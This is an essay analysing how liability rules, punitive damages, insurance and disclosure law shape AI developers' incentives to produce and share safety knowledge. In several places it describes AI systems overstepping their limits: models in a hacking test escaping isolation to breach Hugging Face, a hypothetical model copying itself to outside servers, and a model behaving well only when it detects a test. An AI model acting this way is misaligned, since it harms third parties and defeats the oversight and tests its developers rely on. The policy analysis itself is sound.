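# Liability and Incentive Schemes for Producing Shared AI Safety Knowledge

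## Why the market produces too little shared safety knowledge

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time, do research on how to keep those models from causing harm. That research produces safety knowledge: methods that make a system safer, tests that show how dangerous it is, evidence that a particular system or type of system can do damage, and records of past incidents. Much of the value of this knowledge goes to people who did not pay for it. A rival company can read about a training method and apply it to its own model without paying the company that developed it. This makes the rival's customers safer, as well as people who have bought nothing from either company but could lose their savings to a fraud carried out by one of the models.

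A company that collects only part of the benefit of its research will tend to do too little research. Lawyers and economists have proposed making AI developers liable for harm caused by their own systems or by one another's, requiring insurance, funding research publicly, and passing laws that protect or compel disclosure. These proposals differ partly because the market for AI safety fails in at least two ways, and a remedy for one can do nothing about the other.

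### Two market failures

One market failure is a risk externality, which is expected harm to people other than the developer and its customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with cars. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault that could lengthen their stopping distance. Car buyers have a reason to care about brakes, and will pay less for a car with bad ones if the fault becomes known. Pedestrians the car could hit have just as much reason to care, but they have no part in the sale.

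AI systems can harm many people who don't use them, just as cars can harm pedestrians. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that users harmed by a system can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, while third parties have no market leverage over the company. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works at a company that insures AI systems, describes an extreme case in which a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The model has no customers yet who could respond by leaving.

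The other failure is the spillover, the benefit of research that goes to parties who did not pay for it. The company that did the research cannot charge them for this benefit. Askell and her two co-authors, all then at OpenAI, listed free-riding on the front-runner's research among the advantages of entering a market late.

Environmental economists have long dealt with the same two market failures. ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019) describes both: companies pollute too much because the harm falls on the general population, and they do too little environmental research because they do not capture all its benefits. Correcting the first failure does not correct the second. A tax equal to the harm a factory's smoke does to its neighbours gives the owner a reason to seek a cleaner process. But if the owner invents one, other factories will copy it, and the inventor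 will earn nothing from the cleaner air around them. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, argued that the two failures interact and that the combination justifies a portfolio of policies.

Weil (2024), an advocate of liability, has made the same point most clearly for AI. In *The limits of liability*, he wrote that liability is mainly a tool for dealing with risk externalities and that, alone, it does not effectively solve public good problems, among which he counted alignment and safety research. He suggested prizes, other public subsidies and philanthropy for those problems. The concession carries some weight because in the same month he argued, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), that liability goes directly to the core policy problem of frontier AI.

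Liability can still produce some research under Weil's argument, because a developer that pays for its own accidents has a reason to fund work that prevents them. But it has no reason to count the accidents that the same work would prevent at other companies. The shortfall in research therefore depends on how much of the benefit goes to those companies. A developer with nine-tenths of the market would capture most of the benefit, while one of five equal developers would capture about a fifth. Weil also allowed for a third problem, a winner-take-all race between developers, whose effects the other two market failures do not fully explain.

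### How public is safety knowledge?

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Weil considers safety research to be both. Two developers can use the same idea at once, and a developer that uses an idea will find it hard to keep it secret. This is a standard description of ideas in general, but it fits some kinds of safety knowledge much better than others.

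Methods fit the definition of a public good best. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Any number of developers can use RLHF at once, and once someone has published it, nobody can take it back. An unpublished method is easier to hide than Weil's remark implies, because a rival cannot simply work out the training procedure from the finished product. But staff change jobs and other laboratories work on the same problems, so the method probably will not stay secret indefinitely.

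RLHF also shows that some safety research pays for itself. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) noted in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that researchers first developed it as a safety technique and that it also makes systems more likely to respond helpfully. Trout similarly argued that companies need no special encouragement to try to solve hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, because a company that succeeded would gain a substantial competitive advantage. Safety is hard to distinguish from quality when a failure is frequent and annoys customers. The commercial case is weaker for rare disasters, because it is hard to sell customers a lower chance of something that has never happened.

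Trout's evidence that developers neglect such disasters includes a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question gave biased decisions as an example of a safety problem, that total stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". This is suggestive at best, because the survey measured what researchers think the priority should be, and a difference between two wordings of a question is weak evidence of where companies underspend.

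Tests are imperfect public goods. Several developers can run the same evaluation for dangerous capabilities without interfering with one another. But if the questions spread widely enough to enter training data, a model can learn the answers, and its score is then weak evidence of how it behaves. So a test, unlike an ordinary idea, can lose value when it is shared. A developer can also easily exclude others from a test by writing it, running it in-house and never mentioning it.

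Hazard findings, meaning evidence that a particular system or type of system can cause harm, fit the textbook case even less well. If one developer discovers that its model behaves well only when it detects a test, every company with a similar model would like to know, and the warning stays just as useful however many companies receive it. But the developer can keep the finding quiet, and often has reason to. A method can at least improve the product, whereas a hazard finding makes it look worse and may one day help a plaintiff in court. The finding can therefore have negative value to the company that holds it, even when it is very valuable to everyone else. Some findings also help attackers. Delaney and colleagues distinguished between research on how models work inside, which is fairly unproblematic to publish, and some research on resisting attacks, which may be safer unpublished because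 it would show adversaries what they have to defeat.

A company that runs a system at scale accumulates incident records anyway, but investigating them and putting them into a form that others can use costs money. The records are more valuable when pooled. If a strange failure happens once at each of five companies, someone who sees all five records can recognize a pattern that looks like noise to each company. Unless a victim or an outside researcher notices the incident, the record can stay on the company's servers for years.

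The label "public good" covers two different problems. One is that rivals may use a published method without paying for it, and nobody may want to fund the next one. The other, which often applies to hazard findings and incident records, is that an organization may already have the knowledge but never share it.

### Producing knowledge and sharing it

Producing safety knowledge and sharing it are separate decisions, and what encourages one can discourage the other. In the classic account, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) argued that private firms underinvest in research because it is risky and because they can capture only a limited part of its value, with a greater shortfall for more basic research. But to the extent that a firm does capture the value of its invention, others make too little use of the information. Secrecy and patents increase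 the reward for producing knowledge by restricting its use. That tradeoff is particularly unattractive for safety knowledge, because it leaves other developers' customers, and anyone else their systems might harm, without the benefit of that knowledge.

Delaney and colleagues describe several reasons AI companies have to hold back safety research. The same work can make a system both safer and more capable, so publishing it may give competitors a commercial advantage. Foreign governments may also read it. Papers take time to write, too, and the researchers may prefer to do the next experiment.

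Even without any copying, competition can depress research that a company has to pay for up front. A safety method costs roughly the same to develop whether its developer serves a tenth of the market or all of it, but the harm it prevents at that developer grows with the number of customers. When more companies split the market, each has less reason to bear the fixed cost. Trout, who made this argument, found the evidence from other industries thin. Farber and Martin (1986) found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted this. It seems safer to say that the problem will be worst for exploratory research, which has high initial costs and uncertain results that many parties could use. Trout contrasted this with refining established techniques such as RLHF, which companies have done extensively on their own.

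Any scheme has to deal with both the decision to do research and the decision to share it. A grant that doesn't require publication may fund research that stays secret. A duty to publish may bring out what companies already know but make them less keen to learn more. Even a published method prevents harm at a rival only if the rival adopts it. The risk externality matters here too, because a rival that bears none of the harm has little reason to adopt even a free method that slows down its product.

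### The rules of liability

Liability for AI harm comes mainly from tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever is responsible. In the United States, judges in each state have developed most tort law case by case, and legislatures can change it by statute.

**Negligence** is liability only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so negligence already applies to AI developers. One of its examples is a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment through a hole in the containment and damages millions of machines. Courts judge care largely against existing rules, industry standards and customs. Weil thinks this makes the inquiry too narrow. When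 an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask whether AI companies used well-established safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built such a system given what was known. If he is right, negligence gives developers a fairly strong reason to use existing safety knowledge but a weaker reason to add to it.

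**Strict liability** makes a party liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The law applies it to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite blasting, where the victim is compensated even if the owner or blaster was careful. In theory, a company under this rule spends on precautions until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm, and it cannot defend itself by showing that it did what everyone else does. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubted that courts would readily extend the rule to AI, since judges hesitate to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and typically do not apply the rule to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. They also objected that AI may bring large benefits to outsiders for which developers cannot charge, so a company that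 pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back things worth doing.

**Product liability** is a set of special rules for those who make and sell products. People often call it strict, but van der Merwe and colleagues described it as a mixture whose strictness varies from state to state. It covers AI only if software counts as a product. In May 2024 they found little case law on this question, and the most common answer appeared to be that software doesn't count unless it comes inside a physical object, though they thought some states' courts might well decide otherwise for AI. When the injured person is a customer, the market already provides some of the incentive that liability would, because buyers avoid products they know to be dangerous. Askell and colleagues doubted how far this applies to AI, since buyers cannot directly evaluate the safety of a complex machine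 learning model.

**Punitive damages** are sums that a court awards on top of compensation, usually to punish especially bad conduct. Some disasters would be so large that no company could pay for them afterwards, so Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in "near miss" cases, where a smaller accident happens and the developer can afford to compensate the victims. The punitive damages would reflect the larger disaster that the same conduct risked. Weil acknowledged in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current US law greatly limits such awards. Trout (2024) argued in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this use would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, that small accidents that reliably go with large risks may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates of the link would be erratic. Developers might therefore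 find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Weil also conceded that punitive damages would do nothing about a disaster that happens without a smaller accident first.

**The judgment-proof problem** is the reason for considering punitive damages. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it may owe, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. An accident that does $50 billion of damage costs a company with $1 billion no more than one that does $1 billion. Economists have found strong evidence of this effect in environmental harm, according to Trout's later review. How much it matters for frontier developers is less clear. Trout concluded in 2025 that the largest listed companies could pay a $20 billion liability, but that many of the start-ups plausibly could not. He had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main distortion, but to his own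 surprise he no longer did. He doubted that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, because they care more about the race for the market. An existential catastrophe might leave no one to sue, and nobody, including governments, could pay for it.

### Five developers and one project

In a hypothetical example, five developers sell similar AI systems, each with some chance of an accident that would do $40 billion of damage to outsiders. A $100 million research project would produce a method that lowers this chance by 0.1 percentage points in any system that uses it. Expected harm, the damage multiplied by its probability, would then fall by $40 million per system. But each developer has only $10 billion to pay damages, so its expected liability would fall by at most $10 million.

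If all five developers use the method, the total benefit is $200 million, twice the cost. If the developer that pays for it keeps it secret, the benefit is $40 million, and the project loses money for society as well as the developer. The benefit exceeds the cost only if at least three developers use the method.

The example simplifies by assuming that one method works equally well on five different systems, that adopting it costs nothing, that everyone knows the figures in advance, and that the method does not increase sales. If it made a developer's product worth over $100 million more, as RLHF may have done for its early adopters, that developer would pay for it anyway.

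Suppose now that developers bear none of the harm. Each would spend $100 million on the project and save nothing. Sharing the bill does not help, because each would still pay $20 million for no return, and no rival would pay to license a method that saves it no money. The potential victims would gain, but they would have to find one another and raise the money between them, so nobody funds the project. Trout (2024) observes that liability shrinks the group that would gain, from countless potential victims to a few developers.

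## The case that liability makes developers invest in safety research

A developer that must pay for accidents has a reason to find out what causes them. Weil's case for liability rests on this incentive, as does much of the economics of accident law. The developer can compare the price of a study with the damages the study might save, and it usually knows its own systems better than a regulator does, so no official has to decide which research is worth doing.

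### What knowledge is worth to a company that pays for harm

The standard economic model of strict liability assumes that a company knows the risk it is paying to reduce. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, extended it to injurers who do not know how much harm they might do but can pay to find out. Suppose a developer is about to release a system that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A dangerous system has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and a $30 million safeguard would halve that chance. If the developer knew that the system was dangerous, it would buy the safeguard and save $50 million in expected damages. If it doesn't know, the expected saving is only $25 million, so it releases the system without the safeguard, at an expected cost of $50 million. A test that reveals whether the system is dangerous would let it buy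 the safeguard only when needed, reducing the expected cost to $40 million. The test is worth $10 million both to society and to a strictly liable developer, which bears all of these costs itself.

*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports Shavell's finding that strict liability leads injurers to acquire the socially optimal amount of information, while the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule. Suppose a court finds the same developer negligent whenever a dangerous system lacked the safeguard, whether or not the developer knew of the danger. Without the test, the developer would do best to buy the safeguard every time for $30 million. With the test, it would buy the safeguard half the time, at an average cost of $15 million. The test is therefore worth $15 million to the developer, which is more than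 it is worth to society, because a developer that meets the standard leaves the remaining harm to the victims. But if the court judges the developer only by what the developer knew, a developer that never ran the test was not negligent and pays nothing, so testing can only cost it money.

These results assume that the injurer can pay for all the harm it does. Insurance also complicates them. Bajtelsmit and Thistle showed that it can give information negative value to a company, because an uninformed company can insure against the risk that its activity is dangerous, while one that already knows pays a premium based on what it learned. Insurers can raise premiums after a bad year, so some incentive remains. The model also leaves out accidents at other companies, so a company can do the optimal amount of research by this measure and still do far too little for its industry.

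De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, modelled a professional, such as a doctor, who relies on an AI system whose accuracy she cannot observe. In the model, making the doctor liable gives her the best incentive to check the system's answers, but the developer will pay to improve accuracy only if it is liable. Liability for the doctor is preferable only where getting her to check is critical. This result is also theoretical, and the statistical evidence on research spending comes from other industries.

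According to Weil, liable developers would invest in changes to the architecture of their systems, more research on alignment (making models pursue the intended goals) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them), and more testing before release. He also argues that liability works even when people disagree about the danger. A regulator has to decide in advance how strict a rule should be, and experts who think disaster is likely are unlikely to agree on that with experts who think the fear is overblown. Under liability, a developer that is confident in its system can release it and pay damages if it turns out to be wrong.

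A weakness of that argument is that the incentive depends on what the developer believes. A chief executive who thinks the chance of a disaster is practically zero doesn't expect to pay damages, and so will not fund research to reduce them. Liability doesn't correct that belief until an accident has happened.

### Strict liability or negligence

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil used the incident to argue for strict liability. OpenAI had written rules that forbade such conduct, trained its models to follow them, and tightly restricted the test environment's network access. These precautions failed, though none was obviously careless. To prove negligence, a plaintiff would have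 to establish what counts as reasonable care in testing such a model, when developers themselves cannot verify whether a model is aligned. Weil would therefore add frontier AI development to the abnormally dangerous activities that already carry strict liability.

Weil argues that a developer that has met the negligence standard has little financial reason to study the remaining danger, whereas a strictly liable developer still has to pay for any harm that results.

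Ramakrishnan (2026), a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, disputes that account in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. A Pennsylvania court similarly held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would sympathize with a developer that said its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he found no AI developer that had tried this defence. The developers he looked at all said they had taken reasonable precautions. He would also change negligence law so that a victim of an egregious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless.

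If Ramakrishnan is right, an unsolved safety problem exposes a developer to damages under either rule, and the developer can reduce that exposure by solving the problem or delaying the release. This seems plausible for the worst malfunctions, but it is a prediction about how courts will decide such cases, which they have only begun to hear.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, which he had already raised with van der Merwe, is that it would suppress useful capabilities. If a user asks for code that most people want for innocent reasons but that could be misused to injure someone, a strictly liable developer has a strong reason to make the model refuse. Shavell and Weil have answered that governments should subsidize activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that even a generous general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse this request,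 and that a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would be very hard to administer. The objection also bears on research, because a developer can lower its expected damages by refusing both malicious and honest users, which is often cheaper than learning to tell them apart.

### Harm larger than the company

Strict liability also works badly when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose from three safety regimes: a basic one for $10 million, an advanced one for $50 million or a comprehensive one for $200 million. The table compares each regime's cost to society with its cost to a strictly liable developer, which can lose no more than its $5 billion.

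| Safety regime | Price | Chance of disaster | Price plus expected harm | Price plus developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

The comprehensive regime would be best for society, but the strictly liable developer buys the basic one, because the advanced regime costs $40 million more and saves it only $25 million in expected payments. The comprehensive regime would cost the developer more overall than having no safety regime.

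Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better regimes, since more care might persuade a jury to excuse it altogether. On these figures, his argument holds for the advanced regime. If a court would certainly excuse a developer with the advanced regime and never excuse one with only the basic regime, the advanced regime costs $50 million in total and the basic one $60 million. The developer would still choose the advanced regime if its chance of being excused were above 60%. His argument fails for the comprehensive regime, because it costs $190 million more than the basic one and even complete immunity would save the developer only $50 million in expected payments. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) makes the general point that injurers who cannot pay in full may choose to be negligent.

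The comparison changes if the developer is richer. Under strict liability, it would buy the advanced regime if its assets exceeded $8 billion and the comprehensive one if they exceeded $37.5 billion. Under negligence, even a developer with $100 billion would have no reason to buy anything better than the advanced regime if courts regarded that regime as reasonable care. So Ramakrishnan's argument from insolvency is strongest for fairly small developers, while Weil's case for strict liability is strongest for those that could pay most of the damages.

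Ramakrishnan also expects lawyers and compliance staff to have less influence over a company's decisions under strict liability than under negligence. Under negligence, the chief lawyer can tell the company's leaders that better testing may protect them from ruin, but that argument is unavailable under strict liability. This point does not depend on the exact figures.

Weil's own answer to insolvency is punitive damages for near misses. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the goal is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. If a near miss is ten times as likely as the catastrophe, the punitive award should be a tenth of the harm from the catastrophe that the developer could not have paid for.

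The award must itself be small enough to collect, which is hard to achieve. Under the basic regime, Ramakrishnan's developer has a 1% chance of causing $195 billion of harm beyond its assets, or about $2 billion in expected harm. No court could collect more than $5 billion from it after a near miss, so punitive damages could make up the difference only if the chance of a near miss were about 40%. Punitive damages would work much better for a rich developer, or for a danger that gives frequent warnings.

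A developer might also get rid of the warnings without removing the danger. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, for example, it could lock down its test computers without changing whatever led the model to attack another company. Weil conceded this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answered that the formula should give heavy weight to how far measures that reduce the smaller harm also reduce the larger one. Estimating this is itself safety research, so courts would need some safety knowledge before the awards could encourage developers to produce more.

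The Hugging Face intrusion is probably the closest thing to a test case so far. Weil suggested that courts consider punitive damages in cases like it, though he acknowledged that the risk of catastrophe may have been small, since the models seemed to be pursuing only a good test result. OpenAI had identified itself and could afford to pay. But when Weil wrote, Hugging Face did not appear inclined to sue, and courts cannot award damages without a plaintiff. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance from the time they start using a model internally, or even earlier, though he thinks some risks are too large or too correlated to insure.

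### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can produce safety knowledge directly, by making companies reveal how they work. When several countries considered reforming medical malpractice law in the 1990s, doctors' organizations lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability, even though this would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira (2022) argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that doctors were protecting their reputations, because insurers pay the damages but nobody can insure a reputation. In a negligence trial, the court examines whether the doctor could have avoided the harm and how she compares with the rest of her profession. Under strict liability, it examines only whether the treatment caused the injury, so future patients learn much less about her.

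They call this information a kind of public good and conclude that negligence may suit some new technologies, such as self-driving cars, better than the usual preference for strict liability suggests. Hemel (2016) likewise argued in *Tort Law as a Public Good* that the tort system produces valuable information about how to avoid accidents, partly because two opposing parties investigate the same question.

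Early suits against AI developers fit this account. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before a Google release. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health. Ramakrishnan found similar allegations in many other complaints against the company. The allegations are unproven, but through them regulators, customers and rivals hear about a developer's testing schedule, which they normally would not.

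Lawsuits mostly reveal past conduct, so they contribute more to incident records than to safety methods. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and a confidential settlement can keep the most useful documents out of public view. Making it easier for victims to win compensation can also reduce what the public learns from their cases. The malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan favours would spare some victims the work of investigating a developer, and the public would lose what they might have found. He accepts this loss because he thinks it wrong to make an injured person with a good claim spend more money for everyone else's benefit. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating, since evidence of bad conduct can bring them punitive damages.

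### How published knowledge changes legal duties

Safety knowledge can also change what the law requires of companies that did nothing to produce it. In negligence cases, courts can judge a developer's care against industry standards. If one developer publishes a cheap way to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, and others adopt it, a developer that ignores it will have trouble defending itself after its model helps with an attack. A single paper doesn't make an industry standard, but courts also consider expert scientific opinion, so a plaintiff's expert could cite the paper before the whole industry had adopted the method.

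A court will often excuse a developer if a criminal misused its model in a way the developer could not have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that public warnings from AI experts, and developers' own acknowledgements of the danger, make serious misuse foreseeable. A hazard finding that one developer publishes can therefore weaken this excuse for all developers.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make this effect more definite. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Under the directive's state-of-the-art defence, the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. A manufacturer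 therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance if existing knowledge would have revealed the defect. In a 1997 case on the equivalent defence in the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice added that such knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation.

If a company keeps a hazard finding private, its rivals can argue that they had no way to discover the defect. Publishing the finding makes it accessible to them, which makes that argument much weaker. The revised directive also covers the state of knowledge while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which can include control through software updates. Many developers run their models on their own servers and update them often, so a finding published after a model's release could still count against them.

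Whether liability rewards a developer for publishing depends on what it publishes. Publishing a safety method can reward the developer indirectly by raising the standard of care. The publisher already uses the method, so the higher standard adds little to its costs, while its rivals must pay to adopt the method or risk losing in court. If the method slows a model down or makes it refuse more requests, the publisher gains when its rivals' models have the same drawbacks. But the publisher will find it hard to drop the method later to save money, and it collects nothing for the accidents that the method prevents elsewhere.

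Publishing a hazard finding is mostly a burden for the company that publishes it. Publication weakens rivals' legal defences, but it weakens the publisher's at least as much, because the paper proves that the publisher knew about the hazard. That may give a company a reason not to look for hazards. Publishing adds less legal risk if the company expects a plaintiff to obtain its internal records anyway, since the finding would then come out in court.

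Strict liability without a state-of-the-art defence removes most of these effects, good and bad. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes has a good reason to learn about its own products, and it will adopt a rival's published method if the method saves more in damages than it costs, whatever the industry standard is. But it has no particular reason to publish its own methods. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) says in its abstract that strictly liable firms are indifferent about revealing what they know of their products' risks. That paper concerns disclosure to customers, and a developer that also worries about helping its competitors may prefer not to publish.

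### The five developers under individual liability

In the five-developer example, if every developer could pay its damages in full, the $100 million project would save each of them $40 million, so none would fund it alone. But if all five split the cost, each would pay $20 million to save $40 million, and the industry would come out $100 million ahead.

They might still fail to agree. Any three developers could fund the project for about $33 million each and still profit, but if they published the method, the other two would get it free, and each developer would rather be one of those two. A patent might help. An inventor that saves $40 million itself needs only $15 million from each of its four rivals to cover the rest of the cost, and each rival would gain from paying any fee below $40 million. A patent works only if the inventor can detect and stop a rival that uses the method without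 paying, which is hard when the method leaves no clear trace in the finished product.

If each developer can pay only $10 billion in damages, the method saves each one $10 million. The industry then gains $50 million from a project that costs $100 million, so developers would lose money on it even if they shared the cost, although it would prevent $200 million of expected harm. A patent doesn't help either, because no rival would pay more than $10 million for a licence.

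Under negligence, the developers may have even less reason to act. A court can hardly blame them for not using a method that nobody has invented. If they follow current best practice, they may therefore expect to pay no damages, and the method would save them nothing. They would have reason to fund it only if courts accepted Ramakrishnan's view that releasing a system with so much remaining risk was itself careless.

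Weil's punitive damages could make the joint project worthwhile again under strict liability. Suppose that smaller accidents of the same type are ten times as likely as the $40 billion disaster, and that the method reduces the chance of both by the same proportion. It would then cut the chance of a smaller accident by one percentage point. If courts added punitive damages of $3 billion, which the developers could afford, for each smaller accident, the method would save each developer another $30 million. That would bring its total saving back to $40 million, enough to justify a joint project. But if the method prevented only the disaster, the punitive damages would add nothing to its value, and the developers would do better to spend their money on preventing the smaller accidents.

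## The case that liability discourages testing and disclosure

The prospect of damages also gives a developer a reason not to learn about its own systems. A study that finds a danger can save money if the developer fixes the problem, but it also leaves a document that an injured person's lawyer can show to a jury. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main legal rule for AI, considers this a serious limit of tort law that no choice of liability rule would remove.

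### What a test record does in court

Suppose a developer tests whether its chatbot encourages delusions in vulnerable users, finds that it sometimes does, and adds a safeguard. If such a user is later harmed and sues, the developer can present the test record as proof of diligence. But the plaintiff can use the same record as evidence of causation, since it shows that the chatbot can do this kind of damage. The record also proves that the developer knew of the danger. Knowledge matters because US courts can award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded a substantial risk, and juries tend to award more for pain and suffering when a company's conduct looks bad.

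The developer has to decide whether to run the test before it knows which of these uses will prevail. Ramakrishnan argues that once the developer has a worrying result, it may have a strong incentive not to weigh the result carefully, disclose it or investigate further. In his view, lawsuits strengthen an incentive that the market already creates, since bad results can hurt a company's reputation even if nobody sues.

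Ramakrishnan gives two reasons why this matters more for AI than for most dangerous products. One is that regulators can demand tests or recalls from manufacturers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods, whereas AI developers face no comparable regime. This is slightly overstated, since California and New York have passed laws, which he cites, that require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. But those laws are recent, and developers still decide most of what they investigate.

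His other reason is that so much of the expertise is inside the companies. A university toxicologist can buy a chemical that its manufacturer never studied and test it on rats, but an outsider who wants to study a frontier model usually needs the developer's permission to see more than the public product. Former employees of frontier developers founded and staff many of the independent organizations that test models, and Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of these people still have a financial stake in their old employers. The organizations also depend on the developers for access. So if the developers choose not to investigate something, there may be nobody else who can. Some of the worst risks, such as models evading human control, are still poorly understood, and he thinks better evidence about them is plausibly the most urgent need in governing frontier AI.

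### Choosing ignorance about toxic products

Legal scholars made much the same argument about chemicals in the 1990s. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that no toxicity research was available for over 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and held the courts partly responsible. A cancer patient who sues a chemical company has to show that the chemical can cause cancer. The disease may appear decades after exposure and usually has several possible causes, so the patient needs laboratory tests or studies of exposed people. The manufacturer is best able to do that research, but the patient loses the case if nobody does it.

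Wagner called this "immunity for ignorance". She contrasted it with a "penalty for knowledge", which falls on manufacturers that test their products and find a hazard. Courts offered such manufacturers little reliable protection. Some excused a company from liability if it had done state-of-the-art research and only later scientific advances revealed the hazard, but others did not.

Wagner also distinguished two kinds of scientific uncertainty. Some questions are practically unanswerable. For example, a researcher would need about six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Other questions stay open only because nobody has paid for ordinary tests. Courts made plaintiffs bear the burden of both kinds, but Wagner thought manufacturers should be held responsible for the uncertainty they could have prevented.

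In the same year, Margaret Berger argued in *Eliminating General Causation* that a corporation may rationally conclude that testing and disclosure are not in its best interest. General causation is whether a product can cause a given type of harm. Both scholars wanted to free victims of toxic products from having to prove causation. Berger would have based liability on a company's failure to develop and disclose information about risk.

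This argument challenges Shavell's finding that strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information. Wagner objected that this result depends on victims being able to prove their case without the company's own research. If that research is the only possible proof, a company that does none escapes the damages that were supposed to motivate the research.

The 80% figure shows that manufacturers left most chemicals untested, but not how much of this was due to the courts. Testing is expensive, buyers seldom reward it, and Wagner also blamed failures in the market and in government programmes. She limited her claim to latent harms, which surface long after exposure and could have several causes. If an injury appears at once, or only one substance causes it, the victim may not need much research to identify the source.

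Many AI accidents would also be easy enough to recognize. Establishing that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face did not require a population study. In cases like that, a developer gains little from not knowing what its system can do, and the records that hurt it are those showing that it knew beforehand. The comparison with chemicals works better for slow, widespread harm. If months of conversation with a chatbot made depression slightly more common among millions of teenagers, one family could not prove it from its chat logs. The developer could look for the effect in its own data, but finding it would give plaintiffs the proof they would have the most trouble producing themselves.

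### The price of knowledge under each rule

Strict liability and negligence make different kinds of evidence risky for a company to create. Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove fault and mainly has to prove causation. Ramakrishnan argues that this makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the company. Under negligence, that evidence helps a plaintiff less if they cannot also show carelessness, but records that make the company look careless are more dangerous.

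The earlier example of a developer deciding whether to test a system shows how large the effect could be. In that example, testing reduced the expected cost to society from $50 million to $40 million by showing the developer whether it needed a $30 million safeguard against a $10 billion accident. The safeguard was needed half the time. But suppose victims are certain to prove what caused the accident if they have the developer's test record, and have only a 20% chance without it.

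A strictly liable developer now expects to pay $10 million if it doesn't test and $40 million in safeguards and damages if it does. Testing therefore costs the developer $30 million, plus the cost of running the test, even though it saves society $10 million.

Suppose that under negligence, a court would hold the developer liable for releasing a dangerous system without the safeguard, but not for releasing one with it. A developer that tests would pay for the safeguard half the time and never pay damages, so its expected cost would be $15 million. That is still more than the $10 million it would expect to pay if it didn't test, but the gap is much smaller. But if juries found the safeguard inadequate half the time and doubled the damages because the developer had known of the danger, a developer that tests would again expect to pay $40 million.

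| Rule | Expected cost without test | Expected cost with test | Victims' chance of proof without the record at which testing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10m | $40m | 80% |
| Negligence, safeguard always excuses the developer | $10m | $15m | 30% |
| Negligence, safeguard excuses it half the time and knowledge doubles damages | $10m | $40m | 80% |

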